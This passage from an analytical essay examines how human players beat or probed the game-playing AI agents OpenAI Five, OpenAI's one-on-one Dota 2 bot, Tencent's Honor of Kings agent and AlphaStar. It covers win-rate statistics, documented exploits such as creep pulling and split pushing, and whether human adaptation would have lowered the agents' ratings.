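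Both versions would fit Player.One's count of 22 winning teams. One possible explanation is that the paper counts every different set of five players as a new team, so a group that replaced one member between wins would count twice. The number of winning players supports this. Twenty-nine teams of five have 145 places, but only 115 different people won, so if all the teams were full, some people must have won with more than one team. If this explanation is right, the wins were concentrated among even fewer groups than the paper's figure suggests. WIN.gg claims that 42 teams won, but it seems to count every win as a different team.

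The ten wins are enough to reject the idea that everyone had the same small chance. If every team had the average 0.58% chance in every game, the probability of winning ten particular games in a row would be

$$\left(\frac{42}{7{,}257}\right)^{10} \approx 4 \times 10^{-23}.$$

This is the chance for one particular run of ten games. A streak could have started at any of 7,257 points in the Arena, but multiplying by that number still gives about $3 \times 10^{-19}$. Even a streak of three, anywhere in the event, would have had about a 0.14% chance.

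The conclusion also holds if the wins were not consecutive. Suppose the team lost games in between and played 100 in total. That is a high estimate, since even the most dedicated player spent just under 30 hours in the Arena, according to GamesBeat. At the average win rate, the team's chance of winning at least ten games would be about four in ten billion.

Perhaps ainodehna's team was simply a typical member of the group that won at least once. At a 24% win rate, ten particular wins in a row have a probability of

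$$0.24^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about six in ten million. Allowing the streak to begin anywhere in the group's roughly 175 games raises this to about 1 in 12,000. So the team was unusual even among the winners, and by more than the calculation suggests, because its own ten wins are included in the 24%.

A team that played exactly ten games would need a 93% chance of winning each one to have an even chance of winning them all. If ainodehna's team played 30 games and the streak was its best run, a 60% chance per game would still produce a streak of ten only about 5% of the time. The team was therefore probably a clear favourite, for at least part of the weekend, against an agent that had just beaten the world champions 2–0.

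The abandoned games are a caveat, because a team that wanted a streak could keep quitting until it got a favourable line-up. Line-ups do matter. According to gwern's notes on the OG match, the agent estimated its chances after hero selection at 70% in one game and 60% in the other. OpenAI counted quitting as a loss, which would have ended the streak, but it is unclear from the reports whether the public leaderboard did the same. Even if it didn't, better line-ups could hardly account for the gap between 0.58% and more than half.

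### Who the winners were

Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first team to win. Vice and ONE Esports report that it won in about 45 minutes, with 34 kills to the agent's 24. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened, when the agent had played 459 games.

Player.One gives ainodehna's username but no team name, list of members or ranking, and no reliable source for any of these has been found. The team could have been professionals playing under another name or five strong amateurs. Ten wins by amateurs would be stronger evidence that the agent was easy to beat than ten wins by a top professional team.

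The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average matchmaking rating (MMR, the score Dota 2 uses to pair players of similar skill) of 6,500, according to GamesBeat. OpenAI puts 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so these were very strong players. About 63% held Immortal, the game's highest rank. In the Q&A, an OpenAI team member said the team had only public data on players' ratings, so the average may leave out people who kept theirs private.

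The winners' ratings are the best evidence on Brockman's question about low-ranked teams. An exploit that anyone could carry out should have produced winners with ordinary ratings, at least once players began sharing what they had learned. The average could include a few weak players, but apparently not many. The losing teams' ratings would also help, since strong players may have been more interested in taking part.

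Skill alone does not explain ten wins, though. OG and three other professional teams had lost all eight of their games against OpenAI Five leading up to the Arena. If a good professional team had a 60% chance of winning each game, eight straight losses would happen about once in 1,500 tries. Unless ainodehna's team was much better than OG, it must have had another advantage, most likely a plan that suited this opponent. The comparison is imperfect because some of the professionals faced earlier versions of the agent, but those versions were probably weaker.

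Some recorded wins may not have been genuine. One of the first nine was credited to a single player after only seven minutes, and Vice reported that it was under investigation. Player.One gives the shortest game, apparently among human wins, as 26 minutes and 32 seconds, which suggests that OpenAI removed the seven-minute result. ONE Esports mentions allegations of cheating but gives no details.

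### Whether the crowd got better

If players were learning from each other, their win rate should have risen during the event. The available reports allow a rough check. Vice counted nine human wins in the first 1,932 games (0.47%), and nobody had yet won twice in a row. Humans won 33 of the remaining 5,325 games (0.62%).

But at least nine of the ten wins by ainodehna's team must have come in that later period. Everyone else won at most 24 of about 5,300 games, or 0.45%. So the other teams did no better later on, even though players were comparing notes on Reddit and Discord.

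Two things limit what can be concluded from this. The numbers are so small that the true rate could have doubled or halved without anyone being able to tell. Keen, well-organised teams may also have played first and curious amateurs later, which would hide an improvement among the serious teams. The long wait for the first win is not conclusive either, because an agent with a constant 0.58% chance of losing each game would get through 459 games unbeaten about 7% of the time.

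None of the published accounts follows each team from its first game to its last to see whether its results improved, which would be the proper way to measure learning. Winning teams played about six games each, compared with an average of 2.3, but that difference could arise without learning. Teams that play more have more chances to get lucky, and teams that come close to winning have a reason to continue.

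### A larger test in Honor of Kings

A year later, the Chinese technology company Tencent ran a public test almost a hundred times as large. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye et al., 2020) describes an agent for Honor of Kings, a mobile game in which teams of five fight over bases, much as in Dota 2. The agent, which could play 40 heroes, won 40 of 42 matches against professionals, then 627,280 of 642,047 public games (97.7%).

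The Honor of Kings agent lost 2.3% of its public games, about four times OpenAI Five's rate, but this does not make it the weaker agent, because the two played different games against different opponents. Tencent allowed only highly ranked players, roughly the top 1%, to play, whereas anybody could enter OpenAI's Arena. If OpenAI had set a similar requirement, its 99.4% win rate would almost certainly have been lower, because the few people who won were mostly from the top of the rankings.

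Tencent's test also produced 14,767 human wins, about 350 times as many as the Arena. With that many games, short streaks are much weaker evidence of a repeatable strategy. If each game carried an independent 2.3% chance of a human win, luck alone could produce up to about eight streaks of three. A streak of ten would still be far too unlikely to attribute to luck, but we can't tell from the overall record whether one occurred. The wins could have come from thousands of people who each won once, or from far fewer who had found something that worked.

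### What each view can claim

The average-record view has the most support. OpenAI Five won about 99% of its games by any count, and the people who beat it were mostly among the best players in the world. This evidence is limited because most of the opposing teams were members of the public who played once or twice. A ranking of everyone in the Arena might still have put ainodehna's team above the agent. If "superhuman" means that no human team wins more often than it loses against the agent, this team is probably a counterexample, but the record of its other games is missing, so we can't be sure.

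One argument for the worst-case view is that the frozen agent had a weakness that at least one team could exploit repeatedly. OpenAI Five failed gwern's test of whether players could drag it into a long game or beat it with a gimmick. The longest game listed by Player.One lasted an hour and 11 minutes, and one team found a plan that worked ten times. The argument would be much stronger if other teams had been able to copy the plan, but the flat win rate suggests that few did. Four days may have been too little time for them to copy it, especially if the streak came near the end.

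As for the adaptation view, nadipity acknowledged in the Q&A that humans had the advantage of "being able to learn game to game", and ainodehna's team looks like an example. N0tail had predicted that OG would win reliably after some fifty games, and ainodehna's team seems to have reached that point in a single weekend. The other teams offer little evidence either way, because an average of 2.3 games is too little practice to test his prediction. Irpan's alternative is that a large enough crowd stumbles on something that works. That explains some of the single wins, but not why they came mostly from elite players. It also doesn't explain the streak on its own. Luck may have helped ainodehna's team discover its plan, but the team still had to carry it out ten times against an opponent that almost nobody else could beat once.

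## What the winning Dota 2 tactics took advantage of

OpenAI published a clear account of how people beat its one-on-one bot in 2017, but nobody seems to have published one of how the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in 2019 did it. Most of what we know about OpenAI Five's weaknesses comes from its developers and from players' complaints, and few of those weaknesses are linked to a documented win.

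### The one-on-one bot

In one-on-one Dota 2, two players fight over the middle of the three lanes that connect their bases. Every 30 seconds, each base sends about four computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, down the lane to attack whatever they meet. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying the first enemy tower in the lane. In OpenAI's games, both sides used the hero Shadow Fiend, whose "raze" damages a spot at a fixed distance in front of him.

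According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat the professional Arteezy 10–0 during the week of the championship. Several professionals who had lost to it predicted that Sumail, a top one-on-one player, would work out how to beat it. He lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable, but he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

OpenAI also let visitors to the championship play the bot. The visitors played over 1,000 games and tried to win by any means they could think of. OpenAI did not say how many games they won, but it sorted the successful exploits into three kinds.

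Creep pulling seems to need the least skill. The human walks behind the bot's second tower, where its creeps appear, and gets them to chase him. Each new wave joins the chase, until dozens of creeps are following him around the map. Meanwhile, his own creeps walk down the empty lane and wear down the bot's tower. Collecting dozens of creeps takes several minutes, and OpenAI reported that the bot's reaction time was 67 milliseconds, so it had plenty of time to respond but had never learned how.

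Another exploit relied on two cheap items. Wind Lace makes a hero faster, and Orb of Venom slows the enemies that hero hits. A human who bought both at the start could chase down the bot for an early kill, then use that advantage to get a second kill.

The remaining exploit was to kill the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill and that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it, so it looks more like ordinary strong play than a trick.

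Pajkatt, another professional, had won a game earlier that week, in a series he lost 2–1. He bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores charges when nearby enemies cast spells, and its owner can turn them into health. Pajkatt baited the bot into attacking, healed himself and won the fight. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand.

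The developers could fix this quickly because they knew the cause. They had chosen a few dozen item sets for the bot to train with, and none included an early wand, so they added one. Three days after Pajkatt's win, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting razes from outside his field of view. A wand gains no charge from a spell its owner can't see, which the developers hadn't known. It is unclear whether the new training caused the bot to do this, but practice against wands would have rewarded it.

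That repair depended on somebody finding the trick first. OpenAI also used a more general remedy, randomising the units' health, speed and starting level more widely in training. This stopped the test player who had kept beating the bot. OpenAI did not describe his tactics, so he may have been exploiting a particular weakness or may have been better than the bot at that stage.

Self-play also created problems that more self-play fixed. Two days after Pajkatt's win, the newest version kept losing health at the start of the game. It was baiting its opponents, which were copies of itself, into attacking too aggressively. Until more training taught the copies not to take the bait, the developers used the older bot for the opening and then switched to the new one.

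OpenAI wrote that it could fix the visitors' exploits in much the same way as Pajkatt's, but it didn't report doing so. It also warned that the full game would need a system able to handle "totally weird and wacky situations". *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019), a set of student seminar slides, dates the first win by a professional using normal play to 7 September, four weeks after the championship. By then, dozens of professionals had begun to use the bot for practice.

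### What OpenAI Five could not see

At each step, OpenAI Five received, instead of a screen image, a list of about 16,000 numbers describing the game. It could learn about anything missing from the list only through its effects.

The best-documented case is Shrapnel, an ability that lets the hero Sniper rain projectiles on an area, injuring enemies who stay inside it. Humans see the area on screen, but OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the agent's input had left it out "until recently". The agent learned to walk out of Shrapnel because it could see its health falling, but it didn't learn to avoid walking in.

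It is less clear whether this was still a problem in the Arena. In the Reddit Q&A that nadipity started that weekend, a player called RogueCarpet claimed that the bots still could not see where Shrapnel was, and that they could detect Fissure, a long temporary wall raised by the hero Earthshaker, only when it blocked their way. The developer suchenzang (presumably Susan Zhang) replied "+1" and added that any engineering team will forget some observations. She may have been confirming both examples or just agreeing with the general point.

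Berner and colleagues list area-of-effect spells among the agent's inputs, on a small grid around each hero, and report an improvement to these inputs in January 2019. So by April the agent probably had some information about Shrapnel, though it may have been too coarse to help much.

Berner and colleagues confirm that the agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, but they mention it to explain why Earthshaker did badly in training games, where the agent controlled both teams. If the main problem had been that opponents couldn't see Fissure, Earthshaker should have done better in those games. The agent was probably bad at using Fissure, which doesn't tell us how well it played against Fissure.

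OG had both heroes in its second game, according to Player.One, and lost in under 21 minutes. If the agent had serious weaknesses against these heroes' abilities, they were not enough for OG to win, though one lopsided game is a poor test of either ability.

The developers also found and fixed some gaps of this kind. nadipity said it took them a long time to realise that they themselves were preventing the agent from seeing and attacking a homing missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter. Another developer, jonathanraiman, said that when the map was crowded, the agent received information only about the units closest to its heroes. The input had separate places reserved for heroes, so one player's joking suggestion that an opponent could hide a hero behind a crowd of summoned creatures wouldn't have worked.

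### What the developers scripted

Hand-written rules determined which items the agent bought, which items each hero kept ready for use, and the order in which heroes improved their abilities. The rules also controlled the courier, which carries items from the shop. The developers varied the items and abilities during training, so the agent had practice against other choices, but in real games it could not change its purchases to suit its opponent.

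The agent reputedly had trouble with invisible heroes. Humans usually reveal such heroes with consumable items, and nadipity said that a script decided when the agent bought consumables, which may have contributed to the trouble. When a player suggested special practice scenarios for this problem, suchenzang answered that the team had tried several ways of making such skills easier to learn. She didn't say how serious the problem was.

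OG played Riki, who can turn invisible, in the first game. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes the line-up as an attempt to exploit suspected weaknesses against early ambushes and randomness. About five minutes in, OG killed several of the agent's heroes in quick succession. The agent's estimated chance of winning fell, but it still won in 38 minutes. OG's early success may have been unrelated to invisibility, since OpenAI's program for choosing heroes also rated Riki as OG's best available pick.

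The developers said the agent used vision poorly. Wards are small items that players plant to reveal part of the map, and people in the Arena saw the agent plant four in the same spot. suchenzang thought it did so to free inventory slots for more valuable items. A script controlled when items were swapped between a hero's inventory and backpack. The developers had trained the network to do this itself, and it did about as well as the script, but they went back to the script before the OG match because training had become unstable. If the theory is right, the network was wasting wards to get around a limit its developers had imposed.

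That can't be the whole explanation, because warding had been a problem earlier. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the agent often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. One output of the network controlled both where to move and where to put a ward. The developers suspected that this output had mostly learned about movement, so they split it in two. Yet the developer FakePsyho (presumably Przemysław "Psyho" Dębiak) described warding in the Q&A as "way worse than expected". He thought it had been better in 2018 and couldn't explain the decline.

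### What self-play seldom produced

David "MoonMeander" Tan, a professional who had just lost to OpenAI Five in August 2018, thought it was impossible to beat through mechanical skill. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, he recommended using hidden parts of the map, items and abilities in unexpected ways. Split pushing, the tactic players mentioned most often for beating OpenAI Five, avoids group fights, which were the agent's greatest strength.

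If all five of the agent's heroes gather in one lane to destroy a tower, four humans can delay them without committing to a fight while the fifth attacks an undefended tower in another lane. If the agent ignores the fifth human, it loses the tower. If it sends one hero back, it loses its advantage in numbers, and that hero may walk into an ambush. If it sends everyone, it gives up its own attack, and the lone human can leave and start again elsewhere. The humans also take a risk, because if the agent catches the other four, it can win the fight and perhaps the game.

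Self-play may have given the agent little practice against such tactics. Berner and colleagues report that, at one stage of training, their agents preferred to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up resources in the other lanes. The developers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested that this made little difference.

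Early versions of OpenAI Five relied on winning large fights and finishing quickly. If the enemy avoided those fights, the agent fell behind and often lost after more than 45 minutes. This fits the results from August 2018, when the agent's four losses to professional teams averaged about 46 minutes and its three wins averaged about 21. (These figures exclude a loss in which spectators deliberately chose a bad line-up for the agent, and the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%.) OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes one of the professionals' wins to "various high-level strategic pushes".

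The earlier rules had encouraged the agent to keep attacking. Until days before the championship, every hero in OpenAI's games had its own invulnerable courier, which provided a steady supply of healing items. OpenAI then switched to the normal rule of one vulnerable courier for the whole team. It did not think the change had caused the losses, but the agent had developed its habits under the easier rule.

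More training seems to have reduced the problem. In October 2018 the agent won two games of over 48 minutes against Team Lithium. Berner and colleagues say the final version avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind.

Players in the Q&A still mentioned split pushing as a weakness, though one hedged with "apparently", and none of the developers' answers confirmed it. FakePsyho said that the agent's strategies were more varied than a five-hero attack. He added that it underestimated how well such an attack would work against humans because it had trained only against copies of itself, which coordinate much better in a fight. If so, self-play also kept the agent from making full use of its most effective tactic.

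### What the 17-hero pool may have hidden

nadipity said that the developers began with the heroes they thought would be easiest for an AI to learn, mostly ones with ranged attacks and simple abilities. The pool left out many of the heroes that people use for split pushing. OpenAI had left out the items that control extra units to avoid technical complications, but in the full game, players can send such units down one lane while their hero is busy in another. These limits made the agent's task easier, and they also deprived its opponents of the usual tools for attacking in several places.

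OpenAI's experiments with more heroes don't show whether the agent would have coped with a larger pool against human players. Berner and colleagues found that a pool of 80 slowed early training by only about 20%, but nadipity said that the pool of roughly that size excluded heroes who rely on summoned units or illusions. The experiment also measured progress against other agents, not people looking for exploits. Before the OG match, OpenAI trained the agent with 25 heroes, and its play with the newer ones reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but not professional level.

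A larger hero pool might also have made the agent more robust. If it had trained for months with heroes suited to split pushing, some versions would probably have learned the tactic, and later versions would have had to learn to stop it. We can't tell from the Arena results which effect would have been larger.

### Which causes count against the learned policy

OpenAI Five combined a trained network with hand-written scripts, and opponents could exploit either. A win through either one shows that people could beat OpenAI Five. But Berner and colleagues also present the agent as evidence of what self-play can achieve. Losses caused by missing inputs or bad scripts reveal little about what self-play can achieve, because developers can fix those flaws without changing how the agent learns.

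Situations that rarely came up in self-play are more damaging. During creep pulling, for example, the bot presumably had most of the information it needed, and it had minutes to act. More varied training might have prevented the problem, but developers can't include every situation. A human who had never seen the trick would probably soon notice that his creeps were missing, and this difference between human and bot supports the adaptation view.

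Wins through ordinary strong play are evidence that an agent isn't far above the best humans, but they don't reveal a particular flaw. The people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly very strong players.

The causes in the table are best guesses, because it is often hard to tell which one applies. FakePsyho said that when the agent did something badly, the developers struggled to tell whether the skill was hard for an AI to learn or they had made a mistake. The early wand never came up in self-play because the developers had left it off a list, so it fits two categories.

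| Tactic or weakness | Agent | Likely cause | Known human wins from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep pulling | One-on-one bot | Rare in self-play | Yes, number unknown |
| Early magic wand | One-on-one bot | Item set missing from training | One, by Pajkatt |
| Orb of venom and wind lace | One-on-one bot | Probably an item set missing from training | Yes, number unknown |
| Razes at the first level | One-on-one bot | Ordinary strong play | Yes, by several strong players |
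| Shrapnel | OpenAI Five | Missing input until 2018, unclear afterwards | None found |
| Fissure | OpenAI Five | Trouble using it; missing input according to a player | None found |
| Invisible heroes | OpenAI Five | Perhaps scripted buying of consumables | None found |
| Poor warding | OpenAI Five | Scripted items and poor learning | None found |
| Split pushing | OpenAI Five | Probably rare in self-play | Perhaps the ten-win streak |

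### How the ten-win team played

*OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes all of the ten-win team's victories to consistent split pushing. It is the only account found of the team's strategy, and it is an undated repost of an article whose original is hard to trace. It shares several details with the ONE Esports report, including the score of Alpha Red's win and the allegations of cheating, so the two are probably not independent. WIN.gg writes that two teams seemed to have worked out the best strategy, but its account of their streaks does not identify that strategy.

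Split pushing is a plausible explanation for the best team's wins, since it resembles what professionals did against the agent in 2018. However, players were discussing the tactic on Reddit during the Arena, and a journalist could have read about it there and assumed that the best team had used it. Without a statement from the team or an analysis of its games, the evidence that it used split pushing is weak.

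Replays could show whether ainodehna's team was exploiting a gap in OpenAI Five's training, and jonathanraiman said during the Arena that OpenAI planned to publish them. If single heroes kept taking towers while the agent's team was elsewhere, the streak would be the best example of humans repeatedly exploiting such a gap. The team was probably just very good at Dota 2 if it won mostly through direct fights.

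## Whether AlphaStar's opponents could learn its weaknesses

The teams that beat OpenAI Five knew what they were playing and could keep trying for four days. AlphaStar's opponents rarely had either advantage. DeepMind switched agents after every game in AlphaStar's first matches against professionals, and AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts in its largest test. Its record under these conditions may not reliably predict how it would do against people who had studied it.

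### Ten wins by ten different agents

AlphaStar beat two professional players in December 2018, Dario "TLO" Wünsch on the 12th and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz on the 19th, both by five games to nil. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. According to Synced (2019), every game took place on the same map in an old version of StarCraft II, and both sides played the Protoss race because AlphaStar could not yet play Terran or Zerg. Playing Protoss suited MaNa, whom DeepMind ranked among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he was also a Grandmaster-level Protoss player.

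Neither man met the same agent twice, because DeepMind did not reuse an agent once it had played. DeepMind drew the agents from the league in which it had trained them, favouring those that together formed the least exploitable mixture. The agents had different training goals, and some had learned to favour particular units. If TLO noticed that one opponent relied too heavily on one kind of unit, he couldn't count on the next opponent doing the same.

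Switching agents is a legitimate way to play, since human professionals also vary their strategies from game to game. If "AlphaStar" means the whole collection of agents, the variety was part of its strength. But the ten wins then provide very little evidence about any one agent, since each played only one game.

Five straight wins are also limited evidence of how much better the agents were than MaNa. An opponent that beat him only 55% of the time would win all five games in about one of every twenty such series. The agents may well have been much better than that, but five games are too few to tell.

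All ten agents came from the same league, so the professionals might have found weaknesses that they all shared. But the professionals had little time to look, and some of their usual methods didn't work. In a comment that DeepMind published, MaNa said the games had shown him how much he relies on forcing errors and exploiting human reactions.

AlphaStar's control of its units may also have hidden poor decisions. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, but AI Impacts found that it acted fastest in battles. In each of its wins over MaNa, it reached nearly 500 or more over five seconds of fighting. Human professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in battle, and AI Impacts found no clear case of one exceeding 450, counting only commands related to the fight. The December agents could also see every visible part of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera.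 With advantages like these, an agent can win a fight from a bad position, so its opponent may never learn that the position was bad.

DeepMind credited AlphaStar's wins to its strategy and tactics rather than its speed or its view of the map, partly because a new version that had to move the in-game camera did almost as well in internal tests. On the day of the broadcast, MaNa played a live game against a prototype of that version.

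### How MaNa won the live game

The new agent built an army consisting largely of Stalkers, walking units that can shoot at both ground and air targets. MaNa scouted this and began to build Immortals, heavily armoured units that are good at killing Stalkers. He needed time to produce enough of them, and the agent already had an army that could attack him. He bought that time with a Warp Prism, a flying transport:

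1. MaNa flew two Immortals to AlphaStar's base and dropped them where they could attack it.
2. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them.
3. MaNa picked up the Immortals and flew out of reach before the Stalkers could kill them.
4. When the army set off again, he brought the transport back, and AlphaStar turned around once more.

MaNa lost almost nothing on each trip, because his buildings kept producing units while he flew the transport. AlphaStar had to postpone its attack every time. When MaNa had enough Immortals, he marched on AlphaStar's bases. AlphaStar's army hesitated near the second base instead of committing to a fight or retreating, and MaNa destroyed the army.

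A good human player would probably have left a few Stalkers at home after the second drop. The agent could also have built Phoenixes, fast flying units that can chase down a transport. Some of the December agents had combined Stalkers with flying units of this kind, but this one never used them to stop the drops.

### Why the agent lost

Many people attribute the loss to the camera. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it could no longer zoom out. AI Impacts also thinks the camera contributed. The new agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, which its opponent exploited with drops. In DeepMind's later experiments, agents that had only learned to imitate humans also did worse with a camera, beating the game's built-in "Elite" opponent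 87% of the time, compared with 96% without one.

AI Impacts also blames a lack of training. The prototype had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that beat TLO had also trained for about a week, and they lost 94% of their internal games against the agents that beat MaNa.

However, DeepMind's figures make this explanation less convincing. Within those seven days, the camera version reached a rating of over 7,000 on the internal leaderboard, close to that of the version without a camera. It trained against an existing league, so it may have learned more in a week than the agents that played TLO had.

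An agent with a high internal rating could still have a simple weakness. The other players on that leaderboard were all agents, and if few of them harassed a base with a transport, an agent could reach a rating of 7,000 without learning to respond. AI Impacts' remaining explanation is that AlphaStar had obvious flaws all along and MaNa found one in his sixth game. AI Impacts thinks this is less likely than its other two explanations but hard to dismiss, because nobody outside DeepMind could check whether the December agents had learned to stop this kind of harassment.

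This game roughly fits the adaptation view. MaNa had lost to five related agents, had five weeks to think about them, and then won, much as N0tail forecast for OG. But the new agent, unlike the earlier five, used a camera, so we can't tell whether the camera or MaNa's experience mattered more. A rematch against one of the December agents would have helped to separate the two, as would a game between the camera version and an equally good professional who had never faced AlphaStar. MaNa also played the camera version only once, so although his trick worked several times in that game, nobody knows whether it would have won him another.

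### The anonymous ladder test

DeepMind next tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, where a ladder ranks players by their results and matches them with opponents of similar skill. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the test in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar could now play all three races. It viewed the game through a camera and was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds, although one action can count as up to three in the game's statistics. TLO, by then a consultant to the team and a co-author of the paper, approved the conditions.

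Most players on the European server agreed to take part, but they did not know which of their games would be against AlphaStar. The matchmaking system chose the opponents and the maps. AlphaStar did not receive its opponent's identity either, so neither side could prepare for the other.

The team tested three versions. The earliest had only learned to imitate human games, and played 30 games with each race. The next had trained in the league for 27 days and was supposed to stay anonymous throughout its 60 games per race. It lost its anonymity after 50, and the team stopped the test while its rating was still rising. The final version had trained for 44 days. The team spread its games over several accounts, partly to make them harder to identify. It played 30 games with each race, winning 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg.

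Humans therefore won 29 of the 90 games, or 32%. The 0.6% that humans won against OpenAI Five is not comparable, because most teams in OpenAI's Arena were far weaker than the agent, while a ladder is designed to produce close games. An accurately rated player should lose about half the time against equally rated opponents.

To calculate the ratings, the team used Blizzard's statistical model. If AlphaStar has rating $r$ and its opponent has rating $r_i$, the model gives AlphaStar a probability of winning of about

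$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r_i}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a 300-point lead gives about 70%. The team then looked for the rating that made AlphaStar's actual results most likely. It checked the method on TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, almost exactly the 6,336 that Battle.net reported.

This calculation assumes that the results are independent and that the agent's strength stays the same from game to game. That was reasonable for an anonymous test, but it would not hold if opponents got better at beating the agent with each game. Vinyals and colleagues chose the conditions to keep AlphaStar's results stable, but acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

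The final version was in one way easier to study than the December agents, because it used a single neural network for each race. Someone who played the Protoss agent twice would have faced the same policy both times. But the 90 games were spread over three races and several accounts, so few people can have played the same agent twice, and they would have had to recognise it to learn its weaknesses.

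### What Grandmaster level claims

Grandmaster is the ladder's highest league, for the top 200 players in each region. The table gives the final ratings and what they imply. The last two columns are rough calculations based on the paper's figure of about 90,000 ranked European players and TLO's rating of 6,336.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Wins in 30 games | Share of ranked players below it | Players above it | Predicted win rate against TLO |
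|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 99.93% | about 60 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 99.86% | about 130 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 99.76% | about 220 | 19% |

The ratings show that AlphaStar could compete with the best few hundred players in Europe when they didn't know they were facing it, but not that it could beat the best players in the world. The model predicts that it would lose to TLO more often than it would win. An earlier version had beaten him 5–0, but that version had fewer restrictions and TLO wasn't playing his usual race. On the average-record view, the ladder version was therefore not superhuman. TLO said that its control "doesn't feel superhuman". Nature Asia's summary says that it reached "the top tier of human performance", which is accurate if that tier includes a couple of hundred people.

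The exact ranks are uncertain because 30 games is a small sample. If all the opponents had similar ratings, the margin of error on each of AlphaStar's ratings would be around 250 to 300 points. The results against particular races are even less certain. As Zerg, AlphaStar had an estimated rating of 5,531 against Terran opponents and 6,500 against other Zerg players, but these estimates are based on only ten and six games, respectively. The difference could reflect a real weakness against Terran or bad luck.

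The paper contains some indirect evidence against an easy exploit. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's win rate at different rating gaps closely matched the rating model's predictions. If weaker players had known a reliable trick, AlphaStar should have lost to them more often than predicted. Apparently it didn't, although 90 games allow only a crude check, and players who don't know they are facing AlphaStar have no reason to try a trick that works only on it.

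### Human wins on the ladder and at BlizzCon

Some players worked out that they had faced AlphaStar, usually after the game. Lowko, a Dutch streamer then in the Master league, just below Grandmaster, beat an opponent that behaved strangely. When it had clearly lost, it lifted its buildings off the ground, as Terran players can, and flew workers into Lowko's base to attack his units. In the replay, he noticed that his opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts for selecting sets of units. AI Impacts knows of no high-level player who plays without them.

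Other players found the same sign in their own replays and began to share them. By September 2019, dozens of replays of suspected AlphaStar games were available. AI Impacts reports several recurring mistakes:

- AlphaStar sometimes placed buildings so that they trapped its own units inside its base.
- It crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single, cleverly placed enemy unit.
- It kept using a strategy that wasn't working.

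The second mistake most resembles the one MaNa exploited, since in both cases a small threat controls the movements of a whole army. An opponent could presumably set the trap on purpose. AI Impacts took the replays as a sign that AlphaStar's agents don't tend to learn defences against such tricks, but it couldn't tell whether more training would have helped.

These replays don't show that people were using the mistakes to win repeatedly. AI Impacts doesn't say which tactic won Lowko's game, and he didn't know what he was playing until it was nearly over. Players may also have shared their strangest games rather than typical ones. The replays probably come mostly from earlier versions, so the final version may have made fewer such mistakes. AI Impacts estimates that the suspected accounts won 90% to 95% of their games early on, but at least some of them started unrated and had to work their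 way up through weaker opponents.

The final version's 29 losses would be better evidence. DeepMind published the replays of all of AlphaStar's online games, so an expert could count how often the same mistake decided the result. No one seems to have published such an analysis.

Professionals who knew the system well saw weaknesses in the later version. TLO said that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar sometimes missed some of them. He cited this as a sign that the new camera made the game fair, but it also suggests that opponents could benefit from attacking in two places at once. When DeepMind announced the ladder results in October, it quoted MaNa as saying that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He didn't name them in the quotation or claim that he could win by exploiting them.

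The public could play AlphaStar openly on 1 and 2 November 2019 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention in California. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* reports that Blizzard set up computers where any visitor could try. The article calls AlphaStar nearly impossible to beat but gives no results, and a tally of the visitors' games is hard to find.

The best-known visitor was Serral, one of the strongest players in the world. Fans reported, citing posts by TLO, that Serral lost to AlphaStar four games to one. If that is right, his one win is the only BlizzCon win credited to a named player, and no reliable account of his tactics has turned up. The score would also show that AlphaStar could beat opponents far above its ladder rating. But a few games at a convention stand are a poor test of either side, and Serral had little time to learn from them.

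### Whether preparation would have lowered the ratings

One reason to expect AlphaStar's performance to drop is that it makes recurring mistakes, which professionals could learn to exploit by studying its replays. AI Impacts argues that the best humans don't have enough such flaws to matter, since nobody wins professional tournaments by causing the other player to make the same obvious mistake over and over. Human players who lose that way stop making the mistake, but a frozen agent like AlphaStar can't learn from its losses.

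DeepMind's precautions also suggest that anonymity mattered, though not necessarily because the team feared exploits. Players who recognised AlphaStar might have tried a silly strategy for fun, quit, or played much harder than usual. Any of these would have made the rating less meaningful, and some would have raised it.

The obvious reply is that opponents also know nothing about a new human player's habits, and nobody lowers that player's rating for it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that people often play under anonymous names too. On this argument, AlphaStar earned its rating the same way as everyone else, and it would be unfair to discount it.

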